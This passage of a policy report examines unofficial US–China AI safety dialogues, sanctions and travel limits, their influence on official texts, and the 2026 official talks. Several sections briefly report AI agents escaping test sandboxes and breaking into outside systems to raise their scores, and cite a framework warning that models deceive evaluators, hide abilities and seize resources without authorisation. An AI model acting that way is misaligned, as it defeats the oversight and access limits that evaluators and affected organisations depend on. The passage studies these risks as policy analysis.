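In early 2025 both governments took steps that affected people and institutions in the dialogues. On 16 January the US Commerce Department added Zhipu AI and several related companies to its Entity List (Federal Register, 2025). According to Digital Policy Alert's *Bureau of Industry and Security adopted rule on addition of entities*, the rule covered 11 Chinese entities, and exporters now need a licence to supply them. Zhipu's chief executive had signed the Beijing statement and its chief scientist the Venice one. On 25 March the department added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which had co-hosted the 2024 meeting, to the list.

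A committee of the Commerce, Defense, State and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, adds names to the list by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote, according to BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs the list. One department can therefore keep a name on the list long after the others have stopped supporting the listing.

The Entity List restricts the supply of goods, software and technology. Americans may still meet the staff of a listed body and sign a statement with them, but working together is harder. An American researcher could describe a published test of self-copying to someone at the Beijing academy, but she might need a licence to send him unpublished software for running it. The sealed tests that could help with the Venice proposals on verification would be harder still, because they depend on advanced AI chips.

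Institutions are often more cautious than the law requires. As Bucknall and colleagues note, universities may ask academics to check foreign partners against sanctions lists, and a lawyer who finds a name there may simply advise against the trip. Since 2011, for example, Congress has barred NASA from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China. In 2013 officials at one NASA centre went further and refused Chinese astronomers entry to an ordinary scientific conference. They reversed the decision after other scientists threatened a boycott.

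MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) predicted a similar decline in cooperation. The IDAIS signatures are consistent with this, since people from Zhipu and the Beijing academy signed in 2024 but not in Shanghai in July 2025. But Li Hang of ByteDance and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences also signed in 2024 and not in Shanghai, and the two listings did not cover their employers. The change of hosts probably explains most of these absences, though the listings may have contributed.

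The Zhipu listing may also have weakened the incentive for Chinese companies to sign foreign safety pledges. In May 2024 Zhipu and 15 other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and eight months later Washington restricted Zhipu anyway. The stated grounds were national security, which a safety pledge does not address. Still, another Chinese company considering a foreign pledge could reasonably conclude that signing would earn it no goodwill in Washington.

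On 28 February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that travellers would reveal confidential information about China's progress, or that the United States would detain executives and use them as bargaining chips, according to a Reuters summary (Timsina 2025, *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*). The precedent was Canada's arrest of Huawei executive Meng Wanzhou in 2018 at American request.

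GZERO Media (2025) adds that there was no formal ban, only warnings from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province. Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US* reports that the advice covers Western countries in general and that travellers have to report their contacts in detail when they return. All these accounts rely on the Journal's unnamed sources, so they do not confirm one another.

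The known effects were on company founders. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek stayed away from the Paris AI summit that February because of such concerns, and another founder cancelled an American trip, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *China's government tells AI researchers to avoid traveling to U.S* (2025). The advice probably had little effect on the scientists' dialogues. IDAIS has never met in the United States, people from Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences attended the Singapore meeting two months after the report, and Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang attended the London meeting in 2026. The advice may have kept company leaders away, though DeepSeek had never had a signatory.

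The reporting rule could matter more than the travel advice. A scientist who must write down every conversation for the authorities will probably say less, and colleagues who know about the rule may tell him less. The former official who spoke to DefenseScoop was relaxed about this. He assumed that somebody at every meeting was collecting information on the Americans, and thought a Chinese intelligence report might get their message to Beijing faster than anything else. That works for messages the Americans want to send, but it doesn't help a Chinese researcher who wants to admit that her laboratory's model failed a test.

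### How much could the dialogues survive?

The dialogues depend on visas and exit permission, a place to meet, the consent of Chinese institutions, the legal right to deal with their partners, money, and a few senior people whom officials trust. The table estimates how each degree of freeze would affect these. Only the first row describes a fully observed situation. The second is based partly on past cases, and the rest are mostly inference.

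| Degree of freeze | Travel and venues | Chinese consent | Law and money | Senior participants | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official talks lapse | Open | Given | Little change | Available | Continue |
| Talks suspended in retaliation | Open, but meetings in China at risk | Slower | Little change | Available, without serving officials | Continue with delays |
| Crisis, with lines unanswered | Trips postponed | Withheld for weeks or months | Funders hesitate | Cautious | Pause, then continue on a smaller scale |
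| Travel bans | Third countries or video | Case by case | Higher costs | Fewer | Shrink |
| Contact bans | Irrelevant | Refused, if China imposes the ban | Blocked, if the United States does | Cut off on one side | Stop, or continue without Americans |
| Armed conflict | Closed | Refused | Blocked | Unavailable | Stop |

China has suspended official talks several times to show anger over unrelated disputes. After Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, it halted several military and law enforcement dialogues as well as talks on climate change. Kimmel also cites the 1999 NATO bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade and the 2001 collision between an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter jet, both of which led to major pullbacks. An AI dialogue would be just as exposed. RSIS (2024), a Singaporean research school, warned soon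 after Geneva that nobody could fully separate AI talks from the wider relationship.

Unofficial talks did reasonably well during the 2022 suspension of military talks, and American officials used them to float ideas for ending it. Two of the best-known AI dialogues also began during that suspension. IDAIS first met in October 2023, a month before Biden and Xi agreed to restore the military talks, and the company meetings in Geneva started the same year.

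The main risk is that Chinese officials could delay the approval a Chinese host needs. The public sessions with senior officials, like those in Beijing and Shanghai, would probably end first, since attending would look like resuming the suspended contact. The scientists could then meet without officials in London or Singapore. They would lose their most direct route to the Chinese government but could still agree on a text.

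In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that it said was spying, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his Chinese counterpart on the two militaries' crisis line. The equipment presumably worked, but the Chinese military did not connect the call because nobody in Beijing had decided to answer.

An unofficial channel would face a similar problem. Suppose that, during a confrontation over Taiwan, an American laboratory finds that its AI agents have broken into a Shanghai port's computers, and one of its scientists calls a Tsinghua professor she has known for years. He would probably believe her and understand what had happened. But passing the message on would mean vouching for an American account of an attack on China, so he would want permission first, and the people who could give it may already have decided not to answer American calls.

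In one exercise, the Thailand group considered a similar case in which one imaginary country's weapon killed another's pilot, and the country that owned it said the algorithm had made a mistake. The participants concluded that neither side would believe such a claim in a tense period without extensive evidence, prepared beforehand, about how the weapon worked. A record of tests that the other side had already seen would help more than a professor's good reputation.

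A short crisis would most likely delay planned meetings by some months. The company talks in Geneva began five months after the balloon incident and IDAIS began eight months after it, so that crisis did not prevent new dialogues from starting. A longer crisis would do more damage, because each postponed meeting gives funders and university presidents a reason to wait another year.

If the United States refused visas to Chinese AI scientists, IDAIS would be little affected, since it meets elsewhere. If China refused to let its scientists leave, foreigners could still come to China, provided their own governments allowed it and they were willing to take the risk. If both happened, the meetings would have to go online. The group that met by video in August 2024 showed that this is possible, and several Chinese participants could join from one room at Tsinghua. But a three-day drafting session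 depends on people arguing over dinner, and few would discuss a laboratory's failures on a call that either government might be recording. Fewer people would take part, and their statements would be more formal.

The effect of a ban on contact would depend heavily on which government imposed it. An American ban would affect the organisers most, because the Safe AI Forum and its known donors are American. The Entity List does not stop the forum from paying a Chinese guest's hotel bill, but Treasury sanctions that freeze assets can forbid Americans from nearly all dealings with the person or body named. If the Treasury imposed such sanctions on Tsinghua, IDAIS could lose both of its original Chinese conveners, and Brookings would lose its partner.

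Scientists working outside the United States and China could continue the dialogue. Eight of the Venice signatories had employers in other countries, including Bengio and Hinton, who work in Canada. The meetings would be smaller and would lack the experts closest to most of the leading laboratories.

A Chinese ban on taking part would end the dialogues. Chinese scientists attended the early Pugwash conferences, then stayed away from the early 1960s until the mid-1980s, after Beijing had fallen out with Moscow as well as Washington, and nobody in the West could replace them. Many Chinese AI researchers now work at foreign universities, including Chen Xin in Zurich, who signed three of the statements. They could explain Chinese views but would have no better access to the leadership in Beijing than their Western colleagues do.

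The Cold War is poor evidence of what armed conflict would do to these dialogues, because the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other openly. The nearest precedent is from the Vietnam War. In 1967 two Frenchmen, one of them a biologist active in Pugwash, carried messages between Hanoi and Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor working with the American government's knowledge. The attempt failed, but it suggests that a few trusted people from third countries can still carry messages during a war. It isn't evidence that scientists from the two warring countries could meet.

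If China and the United States fought over Taiwan, the dialogues would almost certainly stop. AI would be among the weapons, so a Chinese scientist who discussed model testing with Americans could face treason charges, and an American might face prosecution too. The danger of an AI accident would be greatest then, because both militaries would be using hastily tested systems.

### Would the proposed remedies help?

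Meeting in third countries is the easiest remedy, and most organisers already do it. Chinese participants then don't need American visas and can't be arrested on American warrants unless the host country enforces them, as Canada did when it arrested Meng. If China's travel advice does extend to Western countries, Thailand and Singapore would be better venues in a harder freeze than Britain or Italy. Chinese participants would still need permission to leave China, wherever the meeting is held.

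A standing secretariat would give the dialogues staff to maintain contacts between meetings and reschedule cancelled ones. In Pugwash, a national group could go quiet for a while without the whole organisation closing. The Safe AI Forum already does much of this work, but its legal home and known donors are in the United States. A second office in Singapore or Switzerland, with its own bank account and enough money for two years, would protect it better against an American ban. One-year grants like the Packard Foundation's make such a reserve hard to build. More money may come from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which was recruiting people with a China background in May 2026 and, according to ChinaTalk, is set to fund more work on the US, China and AI.

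The dialogues' senior participants are ageing, which is a problem even without a freeze, and younger participants would help. Yao and Hinton are in their late seventies and Fu Ying is in her seventies. If Yao retired, IDAIS would lose its most prominent Chinese scientist. People in their thirties could stay in touch for decades, and some of them will run laboratories or advise ministers. They are much less useful in the next crisis, because officials don't know them and because a young Chinese researcher who needs a promotion has more to lose from foreign friends than a Turing Award winner does. Organisers would have to invite both older and younger participants, and accept that the younger ones will say little at first.

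The fourth remedy, rules for contact in a crisis, is meant to address the problem of unanswered calls. Xiao proposes communication mechanisms for AI incidents. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest that regular exchanges between government experts might include a commitment to contact each other between scheduled meetings when something urgent happens. Such rules could specify who calls whom, what the first message contains (the time the incident began, the systems affected, how to recognise the agents) and what neither side will ask for, such as model weights. The Thailand group has also worked on standards for investigating an accident with a military AI system, so that the other country could trust that the system's owner had found and fixed the cause.

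The most useful rule would be permission given in advance. If Beijing told a named person at Tsinghua that he may receive and forward such a message at any time, he would not have to ask during the crisis, when Beijing would be most likely to refuse. Scientists can draft and rehearse the rule, but only the governments can grant the permission, and they could withdraw it. The permission would help most in a short crisis. It could survive a travel ban, but not a ban on contact unless the governments wrote in an exception.

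Sheehan's idea of "parallel" action, which MacCarthy and Schonander recommend for the official talks, would suit the unofficial ones too. Each side would learn from the other's methods and adopt what it finds useful, without waiting for the other to do the same. If a Chinese and an American laboratory had agreed on a good test for self-copying, both could keep using it through a contact ban or even a war. Neither would know whether the other still used it, but each would have its own reasons to continue.

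## What governments and companies took up

The dialogues are more worth protecting from a freeze if governments and companies act on what the participants produce. A resemblance between an official text and a scientists' statement does not prove that officials acted on the statement, because officials and scientists read many of the same papers and react to the same accidents.

### A test of influence

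A dialogue probably influenced a later text if the text repeats something specific that the participants agreed on, if an official or drafter credits the dialogue or a participant helped write the text, and if nothing else explains the match equally well.

Suppose scientists at a dialogue propose that laboratories report any model that copies itself, and a year later a ministry orders them to do so. The dialogue very likely influenced the order if the official who drafted it attended and nobody else had made the proposal. If she had never heard of the dialogue and a laboratory had just lost track of such a model, that accident is a better explanation.

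The test is strict because governments seldom credit outsiders for ideas. A dialogue may still have influenced a text that fails the test, but the public evidence doesn't establish that. The table applies the test to five texts.

| Text | Repeats dialogue content | Credit or shared drafter | Other routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China nuclear statement, November 2024 | Yes | A participant suggests a link | Official negotiations explain it about as well |
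| Chinese companies' commitments, December 2024 | Loosely | None known | The Seoul commitments explain it better |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI framework, July 2025 | Mostly | Yes, through the institutions | Western testing methods explain part of it |
| Red lines call, September 2025 | The idea, but no list | Yes, many shared signatories | None as good, but no government wrote it |
| China's safety framework 3.0, September 2026 | Two of three risks | None known | Earlier Chinese documents and recent incidents explain it better |

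### Human control of nuclear weapons

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that Chinese officials made the same point in their own summary.

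Keeping humans in control of launch decisions had also emerged as an area of agreement in the unofficial talks between Brookings and Tsinghua. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief who led the American delegation, said so two months later in a Brookings webinar, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), and added that he was proud the presidents had "endorsed this principle".

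Kahl stopped short of claiming that the negotiators got the idea from his group. The White House credited the official AI dialogue and the two countries' support for each other's AI resolutions at the United Nations. That credit may have been politeness, since the official dialogue had met only once, and Ryan Hass of Brookings later called that meeting "shambolic". Hass helps run the unofficial talks, though, so he is not a neutral judge of the official ones.

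Ordinary negotiation is still a good explanation. Sullivan says the sentence took more than a year to agree, which puts the start of negotiations around the presidents' summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) reported that China seemed receptive to the idea and that experts expected it to be a key point of agreement. Officials therefore had the idea from the beginning. The unofficial talks had been running since 2019 and could have influenced officials before the summit, but Kahl did not say when his group reached its agreement.

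China's change of position needs more explaining than America's. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), a reporter in Lima points out that China had recently refused to sign a text from a meeting in Seoul that ruled out AI in nuclear launches, and Sullivan replies that he can't speak to Beijing's decision-making. One possibility is that Chinese participants told their government that the American proposal was modest and not a trap. They could have reached the right people, because a former vice foreign minister chaired the Tsinghua centre when the talks began. Another is that China preferred to make the concession to an American president, who could give something in return, rather than to a conference. Nobody has published evidence that would distinguish between these explanations.

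If unofficial talks helped, they may have been talks other than Kahl's. The group that met in Thailand was also discussing AI in nuclear command, and one of its American members told DefenseScoop that he wanted such talks to inform officials.

### Promises and tests by Chinese developers

The 17 Chinese companies that signed the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance's safety commitments in December 2024 promised "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives" and research on frontier safety in areas such as AI agents, according to Concordia AI. These promises overlap with what the scientists wanted only in the general way that most AI safety documents do. The passages Concordia describes include no ban on specific AI abilities and no safety budget.

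The commitments "closely mirror" the ones that companies signed at the Seoul summit that May, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety*. Zhipu signed both. Its chief executive had signed the Beijing red lines two months before Seoul, which is the closest thing to a personal link between the dialogues and the commitments. Wei Kai, whose institute works closely with the alliance, signed an IDAIS statement only in July 2025, so his signature doesn't show that the earlier statements influenced him. The dialogues also borrowed from companies, since the Venice signatories presented their safety assurance framework as building on companies' voluntary commitments.

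In July 2025 the companies renewed the promises under CnAISDA, whose leading figures included several IDAIS signatories, and put slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. The renewed promises are better evidence of the dialogues' influence than the original ones, but DeepSeek, an important signatory of the originals, was absent. AI Frontiers also reported that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them.

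The risk framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the same month comes closer to passing the test. The laboratory's report on its first round of testing, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), covers seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research and development, deception and scheming, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. Every Beijing red line except power seeking has a close counterpart in this list, which adds persuasion and collusion. The laboratory calls its yellow lines "early warning indicators", much like the early-warning thresholds proposed in Venice.

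The people overlap too, since staff of both organisations signed the Shanghai statement that week. But the laboratory also drew on Western practice. It ran its tests with software from Britain's AI Security Institute, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, noted that its choice of risks and methods closely matched American and British work. The dialogues probably helped its staff settle on red lines as a way to organise the tests, but the methods seem to have come from elsewhere.

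The laboratory has kept using the framework, while most signatories of red lines have done less. In February 2026 it published another round of tests, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which examined whether models try to escape and how agents change as they add to their own memory and tools, and proposed ways to reduce the risks. Chinese companies are not obliged to stop if the laboratory finds that their models have crossed a line.

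### The call for red lines at the United Nations

The clearest link between a dialogue and a later text is the public call for red lines made in September 2025, during the United Nations' annual gathering. Many of its signatories had also signed the Beijing list, and the dialogues' participants had recruited others, including Nobel laureates. But the call kept only the idea of red lines, not the list itself, and it was still a request for governments to act, as the Beijing list had been.

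The phrase "red line" on its own is weak evidence of the dialogues' influence. At Davos in January 2024, two months before the Beijing meeting, China's premier, Li Qiang, said that human control over AI was a red line. Chinese leaders also use the phrase on many other subjects. In Lima, Xi counted Taiwan among four red lines that the United States must not cross.

That November, Zeng Yi, who signed the first three IDAIS statements, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led an expert report for the World Internet Conference, which China's internet regulator organises. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, they proposed cross-border early warning and emergency rules for suspending risky experiments and halting the release of models. Concordia thought the report could shape the regulator's views, but noted that official accounts of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned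 AI. By October 2026, governments had reached no international agreement on red lines.

### China's safety framework

The internet regulator's guidance has moved towards the scientists' concerns. Its standards committee, TC260, released a third edition of its safety framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's Cybersecurity Week in Jinan (China Daily, *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary*, 2026).

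TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI already shows signs of "recursive self-improvement", and warns that the speed and direction of this process could escape human control. It also warns that a model may take permissions and resources without authorisation, "actively deceive evaluators" and hide its real abilities. It describes models that escaped their test environments and broke into real outside systems to improve their scores, which fits what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July.

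Self-improvement and deception were both on the Beijing list. Escape from a test environment was not.

The first edition of the framework looks like even better evidence of the dialogues' influence, but TC260 had raised one of the same concerns before the scientists met in Beijing. The committee published the framework on 9 September 2024, six months after the Beijing meeting and immediately after the one in Venice. The drafters wrote that future AI might obtain outside resources, replicate itself and seek power, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Self-replication and power seeking are the first two Beijing red lines. The committee had already listed deception and self-replication as long-term risks in a technical document in February 2024, a month before the Beijing meeting. Either the committee and the scientists drew on the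 same earlier writing, or the scientists were partly repeating what Chinese regulators had already said.

Recent events best explain the new material. The drafters attribute their examples of misbehaving models to industry reports. In August 2026 a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, also escaped a British testing sandbox, so Chinese officials couldn't treat the problem as purely American. As late as November 2025, a report from CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, had ranked loss of control a "medium-low priority" because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. The two documents come from different parts of the government, so the comparison is loose, but the incidents happened in the time between them.

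No official is known to have credited the dialogues. The preface describes the drafters only as professional bodies, research institutes and companies working under the regulator's guidance. IDAIS signatories work at several such institutions, and proof that one of them drafted the passage on deception would considerably strengthen the case that the dialogues influenced the text. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, written about the 2025 edition, is evidence against that case, because it describes a cautious government on which much of the academic debate about AI seems to have limited influence.

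The framework is non-binding guidance. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that it asks developers to check safety during training but gives outside evaluators no right to see that training. The Ditchley signatories had wanted independent audits. The guidance could still lead to binding rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought the previous edition might preview technical standards and possibly regulation. China has begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for AI agents, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*.

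### The ITU's claim about official negotiations

The International Telecommunication Union makes a stronger claim than Kahl did. Its 2025 governance report says that Track 2 initiatives, citing the Ditchley and Beijing statements as examples, "have informed subsequent official (Track 1) negotiations". The report doesn't name the negotiations, and its only evidence is a footnote to the January 2025 study by Siddiqui and colleagues.

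That comparison of policy documents was meant to find subjects for future talks, not to trace whether ideas from past meetings reached negotiators. The version published that May, *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), says that Track 2 talks have further advanced cooperation but does not identify any official text that drew on them. The comparison excluded international declarations, so it could not have detected an effect on the Lima statement. The lead author also works at the Safe AI Forum, which has an interest in whether such talks influence policy.

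The ITU's next footnote is also weak. It cites the organisers' guide by Guest and colleagues to support a sentence about what the dialogues have focused on, but they finished the guide in October 2023, before IDAIS had published anything. On the same page, the ITU mentions the Lima statement as an example of a bilateral agreement without connecting it to any unofficial meeting. The ITU's claim could be true, but it adds nothing to the evidence.

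### Demands that went unmet

The IDAIS scientists' most specific proposal was to spend one third of AI research budgets on safety, and no government or leading developer is known to have adopted it. The Chinese companies promised to "vigorously advance" frontier safety research but gave no figure, so a company could keep the promise with a very small increase in research staff.

China already required developers of public chatbots and image generators to register them under rules issued in July 2023, three months before the Ditchley Park meeting. Concordia AI counted 302 registered systems by the end of 2024, 238 of which were registered that year. The process resembles licensing because regulators get access to the model before release and both provincial and national authorities must approve it.

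But the Chinese rules apply to services offered to the public, whereas the scientists wanted registration to depend on a model's abilities or the computing power used to train it. A chatbot that suggests recipes therefore has to register, while a model that can break into banks may not have to if its developer uses it only in-house. Even publishing a model's weights may not clearly count as offering a service, according to Zhao, so the open copies that worried the Ditchley signatories could escape registration too.

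Western governments have come closer to the scientists' version, though probably not because of them. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers must notify the European Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but European legislators were already working on rules for such models before the scientists first met. President Biden's executive order on AI made American companies report very large training runs. He signed it the day before CHAI released the Ditchley statement, and his successor revoked the order. Neither measure included the registration of every copy of a dangerous model, which the scientists had wanted.

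The demand for an international body with power over states has made the least progress. Late in 2025 Xiao Xi, a scholar of international relations at Jilin University, wrote that there was still "no specialized binding treaty" on AI. China has promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization, which the new safety framework calls an authoritative and open platform. The organization seems to be meant mainly to spread the use of AI and coordinate policy, and nobody has proposed that it inspect Chinese or American laboratories.

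The two largest powers' reluctance is only one obstacle to an international AI body. R. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, told the Brookings podcast that people at a UN conference in Geneva had wanted an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI. He doubted that an international organisation could keep up with AI when national governments were already struggling to. He also said that states never had the monopoly on AI that they had on nuclear weapons, so a body made up only of governments would leave out the companies that build it.

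### People and vocabulary

Defenders of unofficial talks can reply that looking for matching documents misses how the talks work. Edelman says they let people explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability" and can adopt the ones they like. Officials have no time for 100 hours of discussion on one subject, so they depend on outsiders who do. A government that values the talks for their deniability will not credit them, so a test that requires credit will miss some real influence.

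Vocabulary is the other channel. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams found early on that they lacked shared definitions, and in August 2024 they published a glossary. Concordia AI calls it a pair of "parallel glossaries", which suggests that each side kept its own definitions. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua participant, told China Daily that the purpose was both to agree on definitions and to understand why they differed. A negotiator who already knows that the other side means something broader by *anquan* can avoid an argument, but the final text will contain no sign of it.

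This reply has some merit, but it can excuse any lack of results. It also makes it easy to exaggerate what the talks achieved. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation funds the talks, told the Brookings webinar that progress on human control of nuclear weapons "came from the publication of a common glossary". The glossary appeared three months before Lima, when the official negotiations had been going on for most of a year. Its publication therefore cannot have started them, though the discussions behind it could have helped earlier.

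The best evidence that the dialogues influenced governments would be testimony from serving officials, such as an American negotiator saying that a participant's memo persuaded her to drop a demand China would have rejected. The Chinese equivalent would be a leader's *pishi* (written comment) on a report from one of the meetings. Historians may find such evidence in decades, as they have in part for Pugwash, but interviews could begin now, while people remember.

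Participants' careers could provide evidence sooner. Chris Meserole, who helped start the Brookings dialogue, now runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading American AI companies. If its members adopted a procedure he had discussed with the Tsinghua team, it could plausibly have reached them through him. CnAISDA is already such a case, since several of its leaders had signed the Venice statement and its founding proposals repeated the term "early warning thresholds".

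Shared vocabulary is better evidence of influence when it is distinctive. The term "human control" is too common to trace, but if an official text defined it in the glossary's exact and slightly unusual words, that would be hard to explain unless the wording came from the glossary. Dates matter too, as TC260's February 2024 document shows.

Participants can also make their influence easier to test by publishing proposals before governments act. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua wanted to extend the nuclear principle to Britain, France and Russia, and to add detailed methods for assessing the risks of AI in nuclear command systems. Officials could easily think of extending the principle themselves, but if they adopted the unofficial group's risk assessment method, coincidence would be much less likely.

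## Official talks return in 2026, and the dispute over unofficial ones

The American and Chinese governments resumed talks on AI in 2026, so participants in the unofficial dialogues had an official agenda to influence for the first time in two years. Presidents Trump and Xi met three times that year. The table lists the official meetings that covered AI or had it on the agenda.

| Date | Meeting | What happened on AI |
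|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Presidents' summit in Beijing | Agreement to start a dialogue |
| July 2026 | Asia-Pacific ministers' meeting in Chengdu | American complaint about the copying of AI models |
| 20 September 2026 | Trade talks in New York | First AI discussion under the trade mechanism |
| 23–25 September 2026 | Xi's state visit to the United States | Dialogue established and incident channel agreed |
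| 19 November 2026 | Presidents' meeting in Shenzhen | Unwritten understanding on military decisions |
| 27 November 2026 | Next round of the dialogue | Scheduled, but no known public account |

The May agreement had little immediate effect. The governments held no official AI talks between the summit and mid-September, according to a Financial Times report that Al Bayan published in Arabic (Olcott, Leahy et al., 2026). Trump had said he discussed safety guardrails with Xi, but shortly before the report he said AI didn't need any. In Chengdu, an American commerce official complained to China's internet regulator about distillation, training a model on a rival model's answers. For example, a company might put a million questions to an American chatbot and train its own model to answer the same way, which costs far less than developing those abilities independently. Chinese officials called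 the accusation baseless.

### Has the dialogue met?

The official dialogue seems to have met once, a few days before the presidents established it. On 20 September Vice-Premier He Lifeng held trade talks in New York with US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a short China Daily report, says they also discussed AI. Four days later China's commerce ministry called this the two sides' "first dialogue" on AI under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

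During Xi's visit, both governments promised another session in November. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) called it the "next round", which implies that the New York talks were the first. The Taiwanese outlet United Daily News also counted them as the first and reported that He and Bessent had chaired them.

United Daily News reported that the governments later confirmed the next round for 27 November and were preparing it through the same trade mechanism. The presidents' meeting in Shenzhen was probably not that round, since an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, published in the Chinese outlet Caixin five days after the meeting, still described the next dialogue as due in November. No public account of a session on the 27th is known, so the dialogue may have met once or twice.

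In 2024 the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America led the talks. This time the officials in charge of tariffs and chips run them. This gives the dialogue more authority, because a vice-premier, unlike a department head, can give instructions to ministries. It also makes it easier to trade concessions on AI safety for concessions on other subjects. For example, a Chinese negotiator could offer to report AI accidents within a day in return for looser limits on chip sales, and an American negotiator who wanted the reports for safety reasons would have to decide whether to accept the trade.

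### An incident channel without a definition

The two governments announced the dialogue under different names, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and said the next exchange would take place "by" November. China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said "in" November. The White House also said the two sides had agreed to use Trump's term, but the Chinese announcement did not use it.

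AI researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean systems far more capable than people. In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, used it for something "1000x smarter" than humans in every field, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. Trump's broader sense of the term would also include a bank's fraud filter. An official who assumed the researchers' meaning could conclude that no "SI incident" had ever happened, so a Chinese translator may have to explain which meaning the White House intends. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams wrote their glossaries to deal with this kind of problem.

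A more serious gap is that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether an incident means a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who will answer at each end. A definition limited to attacks on government systems would exclude the break-in at Hugging Face, a private company. If the definition covered every stolen model, Washington could use the channel to complain about distillation, and Beijing might stop taking the calls.

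In the same article, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says a hotline could be "a step in the right direction" but shares Xiao Qian's worry that a government could mistake an intrusion by AI agents for a deliberate attack. OpenAI's agents had already got into several websites, including an Australian government data portal, but Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect Washington.

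### What Bessent said about Shenzhen

On 20 November, the day after the presidents met in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions, one that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and another that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

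The first version is much stricter. Some warships have guns that fire at incoming missiles automatically because a sailor would react too slowly. The first version, which covers any military decision, would prohibit those guns, but the second, which covers major operations, probably would not. If a commander orders an attack on an airfield and lets 200 drones choose their own targets, the attack satisfies the second version because a human launched the operation, but the first would also cover the drones' choices. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* similarly asks whether a human would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole, and notes that the administration has not answered.

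Bessent's account is also the only evidence for the agreement. VOA reports that neither government included it in a written statement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's report that Xi said the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". The Chinese foreign ministry made the same general point without mentioning limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz. In 2024, by contrast, both governments included the agreement on nuclear weapons in their published summaries.

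Xi may have agreed in private but been unwilling to publish a limit on his own armed forces, or Bessent may have turned a general remark about human control into a military rule. The public record fits either explanation. A statement from the Chinese defence ministry would settle most of the doubt, but even a confirmed agreement would need definitions and a way to check compliance.

The meeting did show that the two governments could discuss AI during a tense week. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese customers rent. A spying scandal at the chip company Nvidia was also in the news, though Bessent said the presidents had not discussed it. China has broken off official talks over unrelated disputes before, but it went ahead with this meeting. However, Trump opposed "any form of globalist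 regulation" of AI at the regional summit in Shenzhen, so the dialogue is unlikely to produce binding rules while he is president.

### The informal talks before the September summit

Chinese think tanks and technology companies held informal talks with American counterparts in the weeks before Xi's visit, according to Olcott and colleagues. Participants included the Carnegie Endowment and a Tsinghua institute whose vice dean is Xiao Qian. The two countries' leading AI companies had held no formal talks with each other about risk, but some of their staff attended the think tanks' meetings. Few people from the American companies have signed IDAIS statements.

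Participants said both sides feared that very powerful systems could escape control. They also said technological rivalry made it harder to agree on safeguards. They thought the two countries might agree to develop shared ways to evaluate model safety, find ways to disclose malicious uses, and open official channels for early warning when an advanced system behaved unexpectedly or harmfully.

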